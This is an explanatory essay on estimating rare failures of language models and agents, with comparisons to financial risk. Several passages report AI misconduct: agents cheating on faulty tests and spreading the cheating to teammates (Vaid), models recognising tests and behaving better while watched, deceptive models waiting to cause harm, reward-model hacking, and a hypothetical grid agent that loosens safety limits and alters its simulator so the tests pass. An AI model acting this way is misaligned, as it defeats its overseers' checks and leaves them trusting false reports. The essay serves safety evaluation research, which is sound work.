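Suppose query A never produces a harmful answer and query B does so once in 200 answers. If a test asks each query once, both will almost certainly pass. But if users asked each one 10,000 times, B would produce about 50 harmful answers and A none. We can distinguish the two queries by their failure probabilities, but not by a single pass on each.

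These probabilities also determine the risk in use. If a model answers *n* queries once each, and their failure probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If a model answers 10,000 queries once each, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The chance is the same for a second model that fails on one query 63% of the time and never fails on the other 9,999. A developer could fix the second model by dealing with that one query, whereas the first has no query that stands out.

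An evaluator can estimate the probability of a harmful answer to one query by sampling many answers, but the rule of three applies here too, so the failure probability could still be as high as 3% after 100 safe answers. The evaluator can calculate the probability of one exact answer without sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. For example, if a harmful sentence has 20 tokens with a probability of 25% each, the model produces it about once in a trillion answers. However, this calculation covers only one wording, and a model can give the same harmful information in many others.

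### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use per-query probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a test did not contain. From a few hundred test queries, they forecast the highest failure probability among tens of thousands of future ones:

1. They measure the failure probability *p* of each test query.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
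3. They take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000, that share is 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth.
4. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
5. They extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of future queries, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

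The conversion in step 2 prevents forecasts above 100%, which a straight line drawn through the probabilities themselves could produce. Every score, however high, corresponds to a probability between 0% and 100%.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, suppose the fitted line passes through a score of −2 for the top 1% and −1.5 for the top 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in the share then adds 0.5 to the score:

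| Share of queries | Score | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

The worst query in the test fails about once in 90 answers, so an evaluator who asked every query once would probably see no failure. The forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in five.

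The straight line is an assumption. Extreme value theory, which Zhou used to fit tails of severity, allows three families of distributions for the largest of many values. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the tail of the scores is exponential, by analogy with the steady fall in a model's errors with more training. They suggest that later work check which family fits.

They tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The forecasts used between 100 and 1,000 of these to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, a log-normal method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries influenced its forecasts as much as extreme ones. The table gives the average error of each method as a factor, calculated from errors on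 a logarithmic scale:

| Quantity forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set failure probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in use | 20 | 320 |

The straight-line forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit was too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

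But if the average error of a factor of 50 covers the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 2,000 on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether their forecast will be one of these.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of only 1.5. Those failures were much more common, which makes them easier to forecast.

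The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, asked under many different sets of instructions. For questions where the probability of the bad choice never exceeded 50% under any tested instructions, the worst-case forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5. The log-normal fit did nearly as well, with an error factor of 1.9.

All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries in use, which fails if users change their approach after seeing how the model responds. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries because the line on a logarithmic graph would be only slightly longer, but in one of their experiments the forecasts became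 more exaggerated the further ahead they reached.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it uses only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 openly harmful requests, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, with no tricks for getting round the models' safeguards. Each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, and then 10,000 more times with the usual randomness. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

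| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On one try per request, Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer to about five of the 313 requests. With 10,000 tries per request, it gives at least one harmful answer to about 232. It looks at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B with a few answers per request, but less safe with more than 1,000. The other models keep their order, so a buyer comparing all five would have learned most of the ranking from single answers, but very little about how reliable any of the refusals were.

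The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even for a model that never gave one. But if false alarms were equally common for every model, Olmo's result means they could account for at most 17.9% of requests, far below Llama's 74%. This limit doesn't hold if some models' refusals are easier to misread than others'.

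Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. In a sample of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the originals. With the most harmful rewording of each request, the figure was 61%. A test of only five of the 25 rewordings could easily miss one that often gets a harmful answer, so even a precise failure probability for one wording is a poor guide to the request in general.

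A set of such probabilities is more informative. If a share *s* of test queries have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is 1% and *n* is 100, that chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated *s* from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst of the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split can put rewordings of the same request on both sides. Unlike the straight-line method, this method also doesn't extrapolate beyond the worst query already measured.

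### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query costs too much for routine use. *Importance sampling* needs fewer because it draws answers from a substitute model that produces the failure more often, then corrects for the substitution. Each harmful answer counts only in proportion to how likely the real model was to give it:

estimate = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the real model / probability under the substitute]

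Suppose a model can give only three answers to a certain query:

| Answer | Probability, real model | Probability, substitute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 70% | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.002% | 20% | 0.0001 |

The true failure probability is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. In 500 answers from the real model, there is a 95% chance of seeing no failure. In 500 answers from the substitute, the evaluator can expect about 50 of A and 100 of B, which gives

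(50 × 0.0008 + 100 × 0.0001)/500 = 0.0001

This is exactly the true probability. Chance variation in the 500 answers gives the estimate a standard error of about 11% of its value. Getting the same precision from the real model would take nearly 900,000 answers.

Savings are much smaller in practice because real answers run to hundreds of tokens and the weights vary enormously. Angell and colleagues report that their method matches the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They compared their estimates with those from 10,000 ordinarily sampled answers, which would contain one such failure on average. A single failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with any true rate from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000, so the comparison can't confirm that the estimates are accurate for the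 rarest failures. The comparison also left out queries for which ordinary sampling found no failure.

The method can fail badly if the substitute rarely makes the same mistakes as the real model. Suppose the substitute in the example gave answer A only 0.01% of the time. The estimate would still be right on average over many repetitions, but a sample of 500 answers would have a 95% chance of containing no A. The evaluator would then count only B and report about a fifth of the true probability, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

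Engineers have the same problem with physical machines. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, which certifies the safety of ships and industrial equipment, describes simulated tests of a car following another that may brake suddenly. The testers concentrate on dangerous combinations of distance and speed, but draw some cases from ordinary driving as a precaution. If half the cases are ordinary, no case can have a weight above 2, so a single unusual result can't dominate the estimate. This method still misses any failure that neither kind of case produces. DNV recommends stating an upper limit on the failure rate together with the assumptions behind it, such as how well the simulator matches reality.

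Angell and colleagues' version also requires access to the model's weights, which developers of most commercial models keep private. Outside testers therefore need a method that works from the model's answers alone.

### Reaching rare behaviour in stages

Eshra and colleagues developed one such method and tried it on answers that run on far too long. Their RareTrap system replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones. To reach the longest answers, it first has to reach fairly long ones:

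probability of a very long answer = P(long) × P(longer, given long) × P(very long, given longer)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they wanted to know how often an answer would reach 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all at least 492 tokens. By making small changes to those prompts, they obtained a new set of 1,000 whose answers all passed that mark. The longest tenth of the new answers reached 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next set reached 2,243. In the fourth set, 23.3% of answers reached 6,000. The estimate is

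0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

or about one prompt in 4,300. The whole process took 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have had a 42% chance of containing no answer that long.

With Claude set to reason for longer, the estimated chance of reaching 20,000 tokens was about one in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, it was about one in 76, and in nearly all of those cases the model used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer. Eshra and colleagues checked the method against ordinary sampling in four cases with other models, and the averages over five runs agreed. They don't claim the method is accurate for probabilities much lower than those they could check.

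The prompts are the main limitation. They are strings of about 40 tokens that RareTrap picks at random with the help of a small language model, and they don't resemble what people ask. Claude's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter. Changing the small model can also greatly change the result. For one Nvidia model, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in everyday use.

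The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Length does this, so the evaluator can always tell which prompts to keep. But if a test recorded only whether a model helped to build a weapon, and the model refused all 1,000 prompts in the first set, every prompt would tie and the evaluator could not pick a top tenth to start from. The evaluator would first need a scale that rates some refusals as closer to helping than others.

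### Estimating risk without finding the bad input

All the methods so far require testers to produce the failure, or something close to it, at least once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, argues that this won't always be possible. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that would design a doomsday device in response to some rare project description. Testers can train the assistant to behave well on every bad input they find, but this doesn't address the ones they can't find.

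ARC proposes studying the model's internal workings instead. Suppose a detector classifies an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, we can calculate the probability of catastrophe as 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without finding an input that activates all 20.

The result in this example depends mostly on the assumption that the features are independent. If one common cause activated all 20 features together, the probability would be 1%, which is 10³⁸ times higher. ARC gives a similar warning about methods that work through a network one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the second calculates it again and checks that the two agree, which they always do. A method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was calculated would treat the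 two as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of agreement.

ARC's strongest reason for pursuing the idea is that a model might behave well during testing in order to cause harm later. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its chance of acting catastrophically in a test might be far too small for sampling to detect, but it would still be higher than a harmless model's, because a harmless model would almost never carry out a complex catastrophic plan by accident. A rough estimate of that chance could therefore be enough to tell the two apart.

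This reasoning doesn't cover a model that fails only on an input testers can't create, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. Its failure probability on the testers' inputs could be practically zero. ARC acknowledges this and adds that nobody yet knows how to build a reliable detector of catastrophic actions.

In the first experiments, searching for bad inputs worked best. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, when the probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the token, did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

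The ranking of such methods depends partly on how one scores their mistakes. Wu and Hilton's measure of error, for a true probability *q* and an estimate *e*, is

error = *q*/*e* + ln(*e*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.4, one ten times too low has an error of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, because its search finds no input that produces them. They developed a staged method like RareTrap's that works on a model's internal activity, and a measure of error that stays finite when the estimate is zero.

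In models of one and four layers, the new method was more accurate than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could score better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the earlier method for that reason, but someone who has to investigate every alarm might not.

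ARC has since moved to simpler networks and the more specific goal of outperforming random sampling (*ARC progress update*, 2025). *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the conjecture behind this work, which is that a method based on a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by ARC researchers, shows that this holds for simple, wide networks whose internal weights are still random. Its method uses no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling for these networks.

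Networks with random weights have not yet learned anything, so they have no dangerous behaviour to estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes eventually to train models directly against estimates of dangerous behaviour, so that they learn to avoid failures that never occur in their training data. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that it is "a long way" from being able to do this with the most advanced models.

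## Where AI failures differ from financial losses

Analysts usually treat a fund's returns as draws from one distribution, and most methods for estimating rare AI failures treat a model's answers the same way. Most of the relevant differences between models and markets make the risk harder to measure for models, but one makes it easier.

### No common unit

A fund that loses $2 million on shares and gains $3 million on bonds is $1 million ahead. An analyst can add the results because they are all in money. A portfolio's variance, value at risk and expected shortfall all depend on such sums.

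Unlike financial losses, harms from AI have no common unit. Suppose that in every million uses, model A reveals 50 people's home addresses and model B gives one person dangerous medical advice. A fails 50 times as often, but whether it does more harm depends on how many revealed addresses are as bad as one piece of dangerous advice, and there is no agreed answer. Putting both failures on a severity scale requires the same judgment, and the choice of scale can even change the type of tail, as it did with Zhou's toxicity scores.

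Courts and insurers put a price on some harms, but the price depends on whose losses they count. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover.

Money can also replace some of what people lose. After a hurricane, a reinsurer's reserves pay for new houses, but they can't bring back anyone who died. Even a correct average would therefore be an incomplete guide to the gravest harms.

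### Repeating the experiment

An evaluator can give a model the same input a hundred times, change one line, and repeat the test, but nobody can replay the October 1987 crash with different margin rules to see whether the market would have fallen less.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used this advantage to study cheating by AI agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. In one experiment, agents could read a record of a teammate's work, which contained a cheat that produced the expected wrong answer and was labelled "accepted". The cheating rate among these agents was 96%, and it fell to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed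 the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Nothing else had changed, so the line must have caused the drop, whereas economists can almost never isolate the cause of a crash this clearly.

Most of Vaid's experiments ran 14 problems six times each under every condition. This repetition gives good estimates for those problems but much less information about others, and the results apply only to particular versions of a model. Trout and colleagues write that the length of task an agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so insurers' loss records will always lag behind the systems they cover. They recommend using performance tests to help set prices, which insurers cannot do for hurricanes.

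### Many copies of one model

Suppose a company runs a model a million times, and each run has a one in a million chance of failing. If the runs fail independently, the variance of the number of failures is

1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.999999 ≈ 1

Now suppose that the runs share a trigger, such as a faulty update, which has a one in a million chance of occurring and makes all of them fail. The number of failures is then either 0 or 1,000,000, and its variance is

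0.000001 × 1,000,000² − 1² = 999,999

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | about 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures | practically 0 | 1 in a million |

We can't distinguish the two cases by testing runs one at a time, because a single run has the same chance of failing in both. The variance of the *total* differs between them, so here variance is a good warning sign if we can estimate it.

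Weaker dependence can also greatly increase the variance. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With a million runs, a correlation of only 0.0001 multiplies the variance by about 101. Comparing a few runs would not reveal such a small correlation.

Finance has long had tools for dealing with losses that occur together, since covariance is central to Markowitz's method for choosing portfolios. AI differs mainly in degree, because copies of a model are identical, while borrowers have different jobs and savings. But a developer who finds what triggers a failure can fix every copy with one update, whereas a bank can't fix all its borrowers' finances at once.

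Using several different models should reduce the dependence, but perhaps by less than a buyer would hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the software researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in AI-written programs when it compared failures across programming languages. Of the 146 pairs whose correlation could be calculated, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

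Models from different companies also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecast errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions. These correlations overstate the models' shared weakness, because a surprising event gives every forecaster a large error at once. If two models each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 70 percentage points, even if 30% was the best possible forecast.

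It is unclear whether more capable models will fail more independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable. But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, although programs from the same model still tended to fail together.

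### Cheating that spreads

Failures can be dependent because agents share a trigger or because agents that work together pick up failures from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models, and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance.

Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated, compared with 33% of the agents in teams in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs left it out.

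Seeing one accepted cheat had a larger effect:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Catching the cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. When the record already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

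Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 were free to choose. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

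On a second problem, no agents in the networks cheated. The cheating rate averaged 15% across the two problems. If the agents had acted independently at that rate, each network would have had about 29 cheaters, give or take five, on each problem. The actual numbers were about 57 on the first problem and zero on the second.

The zero is also a reason for caution, because it means the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and four-fifths of the agents were copies of gpt-5.6-luna. The cheats did no damage, so the experiments measure how often agents fail, not how severely. But they show that testing agents alone can greatly underestimate how often the same agents fail in a team.

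### Attackers and recognised tests

A test measures the risk in use only if its inputs resemble the ones the model will get. Attackers make the inputs in use differ from those in the test, because they search for inputs that cause failures and reuse them. Suppose one ordinary query in a million makes a model fail. If attackers find such a query and repeat it until it makes up one in 10,000 of all queries, the failure rate rises about a hundredfold, even though the model hasn't changed.

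Angell and colleagues found that even a short search through rewordings of a request can make a harmful answer much more likely. Stronger searches can find inputs that no ordinary user would type. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on *reward models*, which score the answers of other models. The attack searches directly for sequences of tokens and can produce nonsense that gets an abnormally high score.

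Tests can also understate how often a model fails in real use if the model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses, but recognises 99% of tests and never fails those. In testing, it fails only once in 100,000 tries. A test of 10,000 tries has a 90% chance of finding no failure, and the rule of three would then put the failure rate at no more than 0.03%. The true rate, 0.1%, is more than three times that limit. In its August risk report, Anthropic names test recognition as a weakness in its own evidence.

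An AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Finance has a milder version of this problem, since a manager can choose a strategy that raises the Sharpe ratio while adding crash risk. But a fund earns its record in the same market where it will go on trading, and enough years of data will eventually include the crash. If a model behaves differently in tests, more tests of the same kind only measure its test behavior more precisely, and the kurtosis and expected shortfall of the results are misleading for the same reason as the mean. Testers have to change the inputs, by searching for failures as an attacker would or by making tests harder to tell apart from real use.

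### Selecting on an imperfect score

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The score is an imperfect measure of quality, so it can be written as

score = true quality + error

Choosing answers with high scores favours good answers, but also answers that the reward model overrates. To limit the damage, developers usually penalise the model being trained for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's answers.

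Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In their proof, the new model gives extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often but otherwise behaves much like the old one.

A hypothetical example shows why the tail matters. Suppose scores start at 1 and follow a power law with a tail exponent of 3, so their average is 1.5. Training raises the share of answers that score above some high level *t* to 1/*t*, which roughly doubles the average. The same change also doubles the average of exponentially distributed scores, from 1 to 2, but at a very different cost:

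| Level *t* | New share of answers above it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the power law, the model can double its average score while moving almost no distance from its original behaviour. If the extreme scores are errors, its answers are no better than before. With the exponential distribution, doubling the average requires moving a distance of at least 0.31, so a strict enough penalty on distance prevents it.

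Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true quality has no upper limit, and quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit. Neither this result nor the earlier one predicts what will happen in practice. The earlier one proves that bad solutions exist, not that training will find them, and this one requires quality and error to be independent, which seems not to be true of real reward models.

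They then measured two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal in most samples, but one sample, of random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text, but a model that gave the best text found in 1% of its answers would have raised its average score by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the later attack that Zhang and colleagues describe succeeded against a different reward model.

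A later test suggests that the shape of the score distribution is the wrong thing to measure. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler kind of selection, in which a model writes several answers and returns the highest-scoring one. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all six in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer.

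Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where a limit on the number of answers would help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the spread of the top scores achieved 0.36. Predictions based on how often the top-scoring answers were correct achieved 0.98, and those based on the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers achieved 0.97. Their theory helps to explain this, because it shows that selection can do worse than picking at random even when every error is normally distributed, if the errors are largest for the worst answers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results in which selection remains useful despite heavy-tailed errors, as long as true quality has an even heavier tail.

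The choice of unit also matters when training against a reward model. Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs. This left the ranking of answers unchanged but made the tails much heavier. With the usual KL penalty, the score used in training generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. A harsher penalty on large changes in probability mostly prevented the collapse.

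Developers could instead cap the scores, but Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent that trades shares would then have no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a large one. The agent's training would have the same weakness as pass/fail scoring.

### Harm from competence

A fund manager needs no skill to ruin investors by selling puts, but *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that the worst AI failures do require skill. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent could do little damage because its changes wouldn't be accepted. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety limits that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The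 number of outages would then fall until a catastrophic blackout occurred.

If this is right, the record of weaker models is a poor guide to stronger ones. As models improve, their failure rate could fall while the worst possible failure becomes more severe.

Marklund and colleagues prove a version of the argument for an agent that knows its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed goal based only on outcomes. To make such a goal safe, its designer must supply at least

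(1/*a*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))]

bits of information about what people want. Here *a* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, taking the outcome with the highest chance. The safety threshold is *v*, and *u* is roughly the value that results from maximising an unrelated goal. Both are on a scale whose maximum is 1.

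They suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes, but the figure depends heavily on the inputs. If *v* is 0.5, *u* is 0.01 and *a* is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files. This is only a lower bound, so the true requirement could be much higher, but the formula alone doesn't show that it would be impossible to meet. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about similar outcomes, although a second version relaxes this assumption.

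A more serious objection is that today's models may not pursue a fixed goal. Developers typically stop training early and deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything once deployed, and leave open under what conditions it would behave as if it were. Their theorem is therefore a reason to worry about a particular kind of future system, but it doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

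Incompetent models can also cause grave failures. The incompetent agent in the grid example is harmless because people check its work, but if a model controls an insulin pump directly, one careless error can kill the patient.
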